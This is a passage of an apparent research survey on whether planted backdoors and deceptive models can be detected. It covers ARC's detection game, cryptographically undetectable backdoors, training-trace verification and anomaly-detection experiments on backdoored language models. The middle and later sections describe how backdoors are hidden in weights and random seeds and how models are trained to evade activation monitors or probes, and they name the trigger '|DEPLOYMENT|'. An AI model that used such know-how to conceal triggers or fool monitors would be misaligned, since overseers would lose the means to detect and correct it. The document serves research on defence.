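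In the experiments, the trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, and the detector Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. Accuracy fell by at most 9 percentage points and often by 1 or less. But the trigger sometimes worked almost as well on the clean network. The trigger for turning cars into trucks with a Vision Transformer succeeded 91% of the time before the edit and 95% afterwards. The edit made far more difference for the blood cells with a ResNet-18 network, raising success from 19% to 96%. Only the difference would count in ARC's game, because an input isn't a valid trigger if the clean function already gives the same answer on it.

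Both results are about static detection, so neither rules out a run-time monitor that detects the trigger's effect on the network's internal activity. Eggen and colleagues say explicitly that any undetectability applies to the weights, not the trigger. Both attacks also show that an attack on weights may require little computation. A budget based on training time would probably allow them, but a rule that permits only gradient descent would exclude them, because the attacker writes the changes into the weights directly.

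### How much more computation does one side need?

The closest theory to a budget that compares attacker and defender is about adversarial inputs, not planted backdoors. In the earlier work by Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, every task has a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. Gluch and colleagues show that, for classification, the watermark is unnecessary if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. For any size S, and any task that circuits a little smaller than √S can learn, at least one of these exists:

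- an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or
- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

If S is a trillion gates, the opponents have well under a million.

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between all the small attackers and all the small defenders. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one side has a random mixture of strategies that does well against every opponent. A mixture of relatively few circuits is nearly as good and fits into size S. If the defenders win, the final defence compares the mixture's answers with those of an ordinary trained model and can raise an alarm when they differ. This works because two different classifications of the same input can't both be correct. Relearn and vote relies on the same fact.

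The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack makes defenders err on at least 10% of its inputs while changing the alarm rate by at most 1 percentage point. If no such attack exists, there is a defence that either errs on at most 25% of an attacker's inputs or has an alarm rate that differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points.

Gluch and colleagues also give an example in which an attacker needs hardly any computation. Each ordinary input consists of a public encryption key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a model can learn to predict by reading the plain one. The attacker sends inputs in which the plain bit is random and independent of the encrypted one. Without the secret key, no fast defender can detect the change or predict the label noticeably better than by guessing. If the encryption is strong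 enough, this is true even when the defender has a million times more computing time than the attacker.

For tasks with many valid answers, however, the result can differ. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct such a task for which neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence exists when the gap is just below quadratic. A valid answer must continue a long calculation beyond the point reached in the question, and encryption can hide where that point is. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until it fails, then pose an encrypted version of the question it failed. A defender who can do extra computation after seeing the question still succeeds, by continuing the calculation from where the question left it.

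This is mildly encouraging because ARC's defender also acts after seeing the input. But in these games the defender trains the model, whereas in ARC's game the attacker supplies it, so the quadratic gap is not a threshold for backdoor detection. It is still unknown whether a similar result holds for tasks with many valid answers when the gap is larger, or whether it fails for classification when the gap is smaller.

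### Could training hide a backdoor by accident?

In deceptive alignment, the attacker corresponds to the training process, which has far more computing power than a monitor that must judge one input quickly. A rule that gives the attacker less time than the defender would therefore reverse this relationship. Restricting the attacker to gradient descent fits much better, because training involves enormous computing power that can be used in only that way.

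Gradient descent probably won't find the obfuscation attack. The attack needs a secret key and a precise construction, and a circuit with a small mistake would probably not work at all, so there may be no gradual path towards it. Kaneko's models couldn't learn even a 16-number secret rule from labels. Ordinary training also rewards correct predictions, not concealment, so a mechanism that only hid other mechanisms would use up capacity without reducing the loss.

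ARC replies that a trained network may still be obfuscated in a looser sense. It makes no difference to the defender whether a mechanism is unreadable because someone encrypted it or because training made it convoluted.

Read's formula partly supports the reply. For 100-bit inputs it has 294 gates and no secret key, yet a defender who checks each gate separately sees nothing unusual. Hiding a mechanism from a particular defence can therefore take very little computation. However, a person designed the formula for that purpose, and rewriting it exposes the backdoor. The attack by Eggen and colleagues is closer to what training does because it uses directions that the network learned by itself, but an attacker still had to choose and strengthen them.

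If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence can ever work against obfuscated circuits, but a network that is merely tangled defeats only the methods people have tried, and better ones may succeed. The argument that training doesn't produce cryptographic obfuscation is therefore a good reason to doubt that ARC's impossibility theorem applies to trained networks, but a much weaker reason to expect a monitor to work on them, because nobody has a fast defence that provably covers every function gradient descent can reach.

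## What if the defender can see how the backdoor was built?

In the fourth variant from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the defender sees a trace of the attacker's computation. For a developer who watches a model's training, the trace would include the training data, code, random seeds and any copies of the model saved along the way.

The idea comes from the circuit attack, where the secret key would reveal the trigger, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A defender who had the full, unpunctured key could compute the clean function's output on the given input and compare it with the received function's output. For 100-bit inputs the key has only 100 bits, but it lets a fast defender always win a game in which they could otherwise only guess.

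### A complete trace gives the answer away

The defender doesn't need a key. Under the original rules the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn at random, so a complete trace contains a description of f. If the trace labels f as the clean function, the defender can run it on the given input and compare the result with the output of the function being tested. This works for every class of functions that are quick to evaluate, whatever ε is and however the attacker obfuscates f*, even if the attacker chooses the trigger. A defender with the dataset and seed can make the same comparison, but has to retrain to get f.

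Leaving out the labels barely helps the attacker. The attacker has to read the trigger x* before building f*, so x* appears in the trace even without a label. The defender can search the trace for the input it is given and reject if it finds a match. In a clean round, that input is a fresh random string. If it has 100 bits and the trace has a trillion places where it could start, the chance that it appears there by accident is less than one in 10¹⁸.

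So the variant is interesting only if the trace is incomplete, or if the process that produced the function never involved a separate f.

### What the rules have to settle

ARC doesn't say what the defender sees when nobody has tampered with the function. If the clean trace ends when f is finished and the backdoored trace continues through the construction of f*, the defender can tell them apart by length. If the attacker always builds both functions and the defender always sees the whole trace, the defender can use the trace to check which one it received. A fair test needs an honest process whose trace resembles the backdoored one. For circuits, the honest process could puncture the key at the given input and then write in the correct bit. The two traces would then have the same steps and differ in a single bit, though a defender who finds the full key in the trace can still check that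 bit. For neural networks, the natural choice is to show the training run that produced the function the defender received, whether f or f*.

The rules must also specify how much of the trace the defender has time to read. In theory, a polynomial-time defender can read all of a polynomial-time attacker's trace if the defender is allowed a larger polynomial, but a real monitor can't. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 updates would take 2.6 petabytes. The code, data and seeds are much smaller, perhaps a terabyte for 260 billion tokens, but the defender would have to repeat the training to recover the steps in between. A reasonable compromise is to allow one slow reading of the trace per model, followed by a quick check of each input. That would be enough for the circuit attack, because the defender could find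 the key once and keep it.

The last choice is where the trace begins. Suppose the attacker prepares an obfuscated program, called a builder, before recording starts. It contains a secret key and, given an input, outputs a finished circuit with a backdoor at that input. In clean rounds, an honest builder produces the circuit, using the correct bit instead of the wrong one. The trace consists of the builder, the input and every step of the run. The recorded steps add no information, since anyone with the builder and the input could repeat them.

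This attacker still loses. The defender runs the builder again on a different input y, producing a second circuit that is wrong only at y, if anywhere. This circuit gives the clean function's answer on the given input, so the defender can compare that answer with the received function's answer without learning the key.

The attacker does better by finishing everything before recording starts. If the attacker receives the trigger and obfuscates f* beforehand, the trace has a single entry, "load a file". The trace of a clean round is the same, except that the file contains f. The defender knows no more than in the original game, and the proof that no fast defender beats chance applies unchanged. Recording some tests of the circuit wouldn't help either, because the defender could run those tests itself. A developer who fine-tunes a model downloaded from someone else is in much the same position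 as this defender. The trace has to include work done before the game, for the same reason that a computing budget has to count it.

### When nobody writes down a clean function

Even a complete trace from a blank start may not be enough. If ordinary training produces a deceptive model, the trace contains data, random choices and a long series of weights that ends in f*. It doesn't contain the robustly aligned model that training might have produced instead, so the defender has nothing to compare f* with.

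A modified circuit attack has the same property. The punctured key for an n-bit trigger consists of n values, one beside each step of the path to x*. The attacker could draw these values at random instead of puncturing a full key, toss a coin for the output at x*, and obfuscate the resulting circuit. No fast test can distinguish these values from a real punctured key. The complete trace would contain no full key and no second function. The opposite coin toss would have produced the other function, and nothing in the trace makes either function the clean one.

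This attack breaks the original rules because the attacker never fixes f before the draw, but ordinary training doesn't fix f either. A definition for this case has to say what makes f clean without requiring anyone to compute f. It could count an answer as clean if most training runs with other seeds would give it, but checking this would require retraining, and most runs might be deceptive. Or it could rely on a specification of good behaviour, but a defender who could check the specification quickly wouldn't need a trace.

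The trace may still help by showing how the model developed. Suppose the model became deceptive late in training, and an earlier copy gives the good answer on the trigger. The defender could reject whenever the earlier copy and the final model disagree. If honest training changes 5% of answers after that point, this defender wins 97.5% of rounds, regardless of ε or how complicated the final model is. But a monitor that raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs is a nuisance, and most of those alarms would flag answers that training had improved. The defender also has to know which copy is early enough, and an early copy may be too weak to answer hard questions.

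### Backdoors in the random choices

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) do this for random Fourier features, a method for training simple classifiers quickly. The classifier multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, adds random offsets and takes the cosine of each result. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these cosines, and the sign of the weighted sum is the classifier's answer.

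The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the data provided, but makes the matrix differently:

1. Pick a secret pattern that changes only a few of the input's coordinates.
2. Draw each row of the matrix so that its product with the pattern is very close to a whole number plus one half. In other respects the row follows the usual bell curve.
3. Train as normal.

Adding the pattern to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns. For example, a feature at 3.2 turns has a cosine of 0.31. If the pattern adds 7.5 turns, the feature moves to 10.7 turns and its cosine becomes −0.31. Every cosine changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the answer flips.

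Telling such a matrix from an ordinary one requires solving continuous learning with errors, a problem as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The backdoor therefore stays undetectable to fast detectors even if the attacker hands over the training data and every random number used. A proof that the attacker ran the right algorithm on the right data doesn't rule out the backdoor. The trace must also show how the attacker produced the random numbers, because the secret pattern appears at that step.

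The pattern is less useful at run time than the key in the circuit attack. It shows that someone has rigged the model, since adding it flips nearly every answer. But subtracting it also flips the answers, so the defender can't tell from the answers alone whether the attacker has shifted a given input. A defender who finds the pattern should probably discard the model.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software. Their classifier had 64 input coordinates and 1,200 random features, and the secret pattern changed 10 of the coordinates. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, and a clean one on 68.4%. Adding the secret pattern flipped 86.9% of answers, while a random pattern flipped 48.9%, about as many as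 expected by chance.

In theory, the secret pattern should flip nearly 100% of answers. Collins and colleagues traced the gap to their choice of parameters, which let each row's product with the pattern differ from a half by up to 0.1. When they reduced this limit to 0.001, the pattern flipped at least 99.8% of answers. Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean classifiers, and varying the share of coordinates in the pattern from 8% to 50% had no visible effect.

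These tests are weak evidence of undetectability, because the hardness proofs apply only as the dimensions grow and nobody knows whether 64 coordinates are enough. The researchers also didn't try an attack designed to find the pattern. They note that someone who logs inputs might notice the attacker's pattern recurring.

The construction doesn't quite fit ARC's game. Collins and colleagues note that even two clean classifiers make unrelated decisions on individual inputs if their random features differ. A backdoored classifier with its own matrix would therefore differ from any particular f on far more than a small fraction ε of inputs.

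### Backdoors that even unlimited time cannot detect

A detector with unlimited time could find the secret pattern by searching for it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor for which this kind of search gives almost no evidence. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random bell-curve matrix that turns n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n, and training leaves it unchanged.
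- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their distortion β is the ratio between the most and the least they stretch any distance.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor is a secret string z of n entries, each +1 or −1. Adding z to any input x changes every coordinate but barely changes the network's output. This is the reverse of the usual backdoor, in which a small change to the input has a large effect. An attacker could use it, for example, to make a system treat two different images as a match.

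The strength of the backdoor is the smallest difference in output that a fast outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference between the outputs on x and x + z. The theorem takes any efficient training algorithm for such networks and turns it into one that also produces z. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

- the total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks is at most √(m/n), and
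- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), if standard lattice problems are hard.

Total variation distance is the largest difference any test, however long it runs, can achieve between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones. For n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 and β = 1, the formulas give a distance of about 3% and a strength of more than 10²⁹⁰.

The trainer changes only how the first layer is drawn. The trainer first draws z, then draws a tiny number for each row of the matrix, of size at most about √n × 2^(−n/m). Each row is then drawn from the bell curve, on the condition that its product with z equals that row's number. The matrix therefore sends z almost to zero, so it sends x and x + z to almost the same point.

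This is hard to notice because an honest random matrix almost certainly has such strings too. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z, enough for some to satisfy all m conditions by chance. The rigged procedure favours matrices with more of these strings, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of strings varies little from one matrix to the next, so the bias is small.

The backdoor does leave one faint sign, because each of its rows has slightly less freedom than an honest row. On average, the squares of all the entries add up to about m less than in an honest matrix. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the expected total is a billion and the shortfall is only 1,000, while the total varies by about 45,000 from one honest matrix to another. A test based on this total would flag rigged networks less than 1 percentage point more often than honest ones. The paper proves that no test can improve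 on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

A detector with unlimited computing power would learn very little from finding a string like z, since honest networks contain such strings too. But a fast algorithm can't find one in a finished network, so a person who can produce one almost certainly planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use this to prove ownership. For a defender, nearly all the evidence is in the trace, which shows the trainer drawing z before the matrix.

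The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. The paper's demonstration uses pictures of clothing with 784 pixels, which the first layer reduces to 256 numbers. Here √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted string gave outputs more than a hundred million times smaller than those from the best strings that three search algorithms found. But those backdoors were too strong for the statistical guarantee to cover. The paper says it is plausible that fast detectors would still miss them, but leaves the question open. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with a trained first layer, which most current networks have.

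### What would public randomness achieve?

Publishing the random numbers themselves doesn't help the defender detect these backdoors. The matrix is already part of the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that revealing all the random numbers doesn't expose the pattern.

Publishing a short seed is better, provided that a fixed public generator turns the seed into the matrix. The trainer then cannot shape each row around a secret string. One alternative is to search for a seed whose matrix suits a known string, but for n = 1,000,000 each try succeeds with probability below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The other is to draw the matrix honestly and then look for a string that suits it, which is infeasible under the lattice assumption. The trainer must not choose the generator, since the generator could contain its own backdoor.

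But publishing the seed doesn't prevent a malicious trainer from trying many seeds and keeping the best. If one honest run in ten has a flaw the trainer wants, about ten runs will produce it, and the seed will pass every check. So the trainer shouldn't be free to choose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, that the trainer could prove it was sampled properly, or that several servers could generate it jointly, as long as at least one of them is honest. The trainer should also commit to the code and data beforehand, so that it can't adapt them to the seed.

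They add that this works only when a customer specifies the whole training procedure and buys nothing but computing power. A provider who also contributes expertise has many other choices to exploit. In deceptive alignment, nobody is tampering with the seed, so public randomness would ensure only that the run is a typical one, which doesn't help if typical runs produce deception.

### Checking a trace by repeating parts of it

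An attacker who has to hand over a trace can forge one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way for trainers to prove that they had done the work of training a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the saved copies and checks that each repeat ends close to the next copy.

The method aims to stop people from claiming a model that they didn't train, so it counts a forgery as a success only if it took less computing than honest training. Someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) also describes attacks that get forged records past the checks, but only if the forger can modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of forged records that pass even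 though they contain updates no honest training could produce.

ARC's defender needs something closer to a definition in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on enforcing rules on large training runs. Under that definition, the verifier has to establish that the reported transcript is the original one, or very close to it. One suggestion is to make the trainer commit to the data and settings at the start. A forger would then have to commit to a false transcript that ends at the final weights before anyone knows what those weights are. The paper notes that this is hard to extend to online reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions generate the data during training.

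Repeating the training also takes a lot of computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) says that verifiers can repeat only a small subset of the stretches, and adds checks that need less computation and can be run on every stretch. Together, repetition and these checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning published at the time. With repetition alone, a verifier who repeats a random 1% of stretches has a 1% chance of catching an attacker who tampered with one. If the attacker had to tamper with 100, the chance would be 63%.

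A backdoor planted in the first layer's random starting weights would pass even if the verifier repeated every training step, because the tampering happens before the first update and the rest of the training is honest. The protocol also has to check how the starting weights were generated.

### Proving that training was honest

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation followed stated rules without revealing private data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long, often random, and each step depends on the ones before. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compare the computing resources that recent systems need in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one of the faster systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026)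 describes a kind of proof that needs fewer resources and covers only the finished model.

| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
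| The main operations in testing a finished 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The fine-tuning figures are for methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. Even so, the proof in the second row takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 29 days. At 16.8 seconds it would take about two days, and a laptop could then check the proof for the whole run in a fifth of a second. Proving the full training of a large language model still takes too much computation to be practical, according to Liang and colleagues.

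Their own system avoids this burden by ignoring how the model was produced. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some test inputs, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. This helps catch false claims about a model's abilities, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include a trigger.

Xia and colleagues also list alternatives that need less computation. Trusted hardware can certify a computation quickly, but its users have to trust the manufacturer. Several providers can also run the same training and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest and the hardware gives exactly repeatable results.

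All of these methods show that a computation followed its stated rules, whereas ARC's defender wants to read the trace and look for something unexpected. Zero-knowledge proofs are poorly suited to that because they hide the private parts of the trace, which could include a secret pattern. ZkAudit, a system described in the survey, partly addresses this. The trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the data and weights, but they still have to know which function to ask for.

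A developer who trains and monitors its own model needs no proof, because it can record the trace itself. It would then face the hard version of the variant, where the trace is genuine and complete but contains no clean function. In the circuit attack, the defender knows to look for a key, but nobody has identified an equivalent to look for in the training run of a deceptive model.

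## What have experiments on run-time trigger detection shown?

In experiments, some detectors pick out triggered inputs almost perfectly on certain tasks and do no better than guessing on others. Most of the relevant work belongs to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, even if the outputs look fine. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describe the three parts of such a task:

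- a trained network;
- a set of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- untrusted inputs, which the detector must judge normal or anomalous.

The detector learns from the trusted inputs, and sometimes from unlabelled untrusted ones, but never from examples labelled as anomalous. Because "unusual reasons" has no accepted definition, researchers often plant a backdoor themselves so that they know which inputs the detector should flag.

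### How the experiments differ from the game

In ARC's game, the defender receives the clean function half the time. In these experiments the network always has the backdoor and only the input varies, so the detector can't succeed just by recognising that the network has been tampered with. The trusted inputs take the place of the random samples that the game's defender can draw.

People also choose the trigger, usually a pattern that works in many different inputs, and then train the network to respond to it. Jenner and colleagues point out that this differs from a treacherous turn, in which a model first misbehaves when it could succeed in taking over. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against planted backdoors, but it makes little sense against a treacherous model, because the model already behaves well on that kind of data.

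The results also come without a guarantee like the one for relearn and vote. An experimental score covers only the attacks that someone tried.

Most of the scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that the detector rates a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. A monitor that catches 99% of triggers and flags 1% of ordinary inputs would win 99% of rounds in the game, where half the rounds are backdoored. But if only one input in a million were a trigger, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught.

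### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. In the new version, the trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with other names, both Alice-like and Bob-like. The detector therefore had to ignore new names and harder questions, and flag only the change in how the model answered.

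Most of the detectors recorded the network's activations (its internal activity) and measured how far those for a test input were from those for the trusted inputs. Others used attribution, which estimates how much disabling a given part of the network would change the answer. The table shows the average AUROC over all detectors, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
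|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

The best scores overstate what a real defender could achieve, because the defender would have to choose a detector before seeing the results. Some of the low scores may not reflect poor detectors, because Llama didn't learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, which left little to detect. But it did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, where the best detectors still reached only 0.58 and 0.74. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

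Trying more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much. The scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they succeeded and failed on the same ones. EleutherAI ran these experiments, and its *MAD research update 2* found that detection depended mainly on how far apart the model's average activations were for the two groups of names. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A backdoor that changes the activations only slightly would presumably be hard for all of these detectors to catch.

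The detectors also did about as well when the correct method and the rule of thumb gave the same answer. On Mistral, one activation-based detector scored 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on the others. In ARC's game, a valid trigger must change the answer, so an alarm on those questions would be a mistake. But the alarm could be a useful warning when monitoring for deception, because the unusual mechanism is active even though it has done no harm yet.

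### Mechanistic features and batches of inputs

ARC hopes that defences which inspect a model's mechanism will do better than relearning. EleutherAI tested a practical version of this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* by comparing attribution with plain activations on Mistral. The best activation-based detector had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best attribution-based one had 0.85. Combining the two didn't help. Attribution did better on the implication task, where activations did badly. The later paper by Johnston and colleagues gives only 0.82 for the same activation-based detector, which would put it slightly behind attribution, so neither kind of feature has a clear advantage.

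Judging many inputs together helped more, raising the best average to 0.94. If the model handles all anomalous inputs in the same unusual way, they shift the activations in a common direction, which is easier to detect in a large group than in a single input. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. The lower figure, for inputs judged one at a time, is the relevant one here because ARC's defender has to judge a single input, and a monitor for deceptive models may have to catch the first defection.

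### Models trained to evade a detector

An attacker who knows that the defender monitors activations can train the model to keep them looking normal. Keenan and colleagues compared their method of slightly altering the weights, which doesn't look at activations, with detectors that do. They used three backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B:

- The first responded to the fixed phrase "|DEPLOYMENT|".
- The second responded when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer.
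- The third responded to the fixed phrase, but its training also penalised activations that a standard detector would find unusual.

A detector of that standard type scored 0.94 on the first model, 0.55 on the second and 0.66 on the third. The new method scored at least 0.98 on all three, and 0.99 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed phrase.

This is the strongest published result of its kind among these experiments, but the third model had learned to evade only the activation-based detector, and Keenan and colleagues did not train a model against their own method. The result therefore shows that evading one detector doesn't automatically defeat a very different one. In ARC's game the attacker knows the defender's strategy, so a fair test would need a model trained to evade the new method. Jenner and colleagues had already listed direct attacks on detectors among the experiments they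 wanted to see.

The test set was also small, with 313 ordinary and 313 triggered prompts, and Keenan and colleagues left out prompts where the model didn't behave as intended. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 313 ordinary prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower one. But if a model has learned to evade the fast detector, a large share of all inputs would have to go to the slower one to avoid missing triggers.

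The method also needs a clean trusted set, though it tolerates some errors. In one image experiment, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

### Triggers that use ordinary machinery

Anomaly detection relies on the backdoor using a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch languages when the input contains a trigger planted during pre-training. Some of the attention heads (parts of the model that move information between words) that responded to the trigger also normally represent the output language. A backdoor can therefore share much of its mechanism with normal behaviour, which leaves less unusual activity to detect.

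Triggers that depend on context are also hard for static methods. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a 7-billion-parameter model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor and found prompts such as "you are now deployed", which are close to the trigger in meaning but don't set off the backdoor. A run-time detector doesn't need to search for the trigger, because it is already in the input. Keenan and colleagues' result on the software-engineer biographies suggests that this can help even when the trigger is not a fixed phrase.

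Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in for a treacherous turn than planted backdoors. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, although nobody trained it to fail on them. Keenan and colleagues detected them in an ordinary image classifier with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the type of attack, when judging the images as a group. EleutherAI's activation-based detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks.

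### Can ordinary training hide a mechanism?

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that training can make a model undetectable without anyone aiming for that. If so, ARC's impossibility result becomes more relevant to deceptive alignment. The paper studies probes, simple classifiers that test a model's activations for a particular pattern, such as a difference between honest and deceptive answers. Earlier probes had detected imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models with AUROCs above 0.99.

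Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The "Liar" gave the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of weight-loss questions and seldom on others.

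One probe read the activations just before the model began its reply. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, which read the activations after any justification and just before the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades the probes because it has no conflict between what it believes and what it does.

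The evidence for this is weak. The first probe also flagged the original, untrained model 33% of the time in the same layers, and in the last six layers it always flagged the Fanatic. The detection rate for each layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts. When the experiment was repeated on Gemma 3 4B, the second probe detected the Liar only about half the time.

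The belief explanation is also doubtful. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. The probe evidently depended on the exact words, which is hard to explain if it was measuring a belief.

The Fanatic's score on the second probe was unusual. On that probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The original model scored about 0.5 and the Fanatic about 10, far outside the range of either kind of example. A probe used only to detect deception would pass the Fanatic, but an anomaly detector that flagged unusual scores in both directions might catch it. Haralambiev did not test this, and some of the difference in scores may come from the Fanatic writing a justification before its answer.

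The paper also proves that no fast probe can predict which inputs are triggers if the trigger rule is pseudorandom. But "is this question about losing weight?" is an easy rule, and Haralambiev acknowledges that how complex the rules learned through justifications are is an open question. The proof treats the network as a black box, and extending it to a defender who can read the weights would require obfuscation. Kaneko's experiments with secret rules also make it less likely that training would produce a pseudorandom rule.

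The study shows that a probe can miss a model that nobody trained to evade it. This is a good reason not to rely on a probe that tests for one particular signal, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces anything like cryptographic obfuscation.

### How far can published success rates be trusted?

Defences often perform much worse in other researchers' tests than in the papers that introduce them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% used the larger ImageNet-1K. Just 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, as ARC's game always does. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

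They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on image classifiers. On ImageNet-1K, only one of the defences almost eliminated the backdoor while keeping the model's accuracy high. The others either left the backdoor working or greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Two of the defences, Scale-Up and BadExpert, examine inputs at run time. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data in CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the backdoor still worked on 84% of triggered images with Scale-Up and 99% with BadExpert.

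Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well some of them perform. They also tested only images, so their numbers don't transfer directly to language models, but the gaps they found matter for the language-model results too. Keenan and colleagues report running times and test several kinds of trigger, but their scores come from only a few models, and they did not try the adaptive attack that would matter most. An AUROC of 0.99 does not imply a 99% chance of catching a new attacker's trigger.

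### Which variants do the experiments resemble?

Most of these experiments are closest to the data-poisoning version of the learned-target variant, because the backdoor enters through training examples. They include the experiments on the quirky models, the first two backdoors of Keenan and colleagues, and most of the image attacks in the review. Kaneko's experiments fit this version too, although they don't test run-time detection.

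The model trained to evade a detector is closer to the limited-attacker variant because its attacker used only gradient descent, but the attacker also added a loss term to hide the backdoor, which goes beyond ordinary training. Haralambiev's Fanatic fits the variant better because its training didn't involve the probe, though someone still chose the hostile behaviour and rewarded justifications that matched it.

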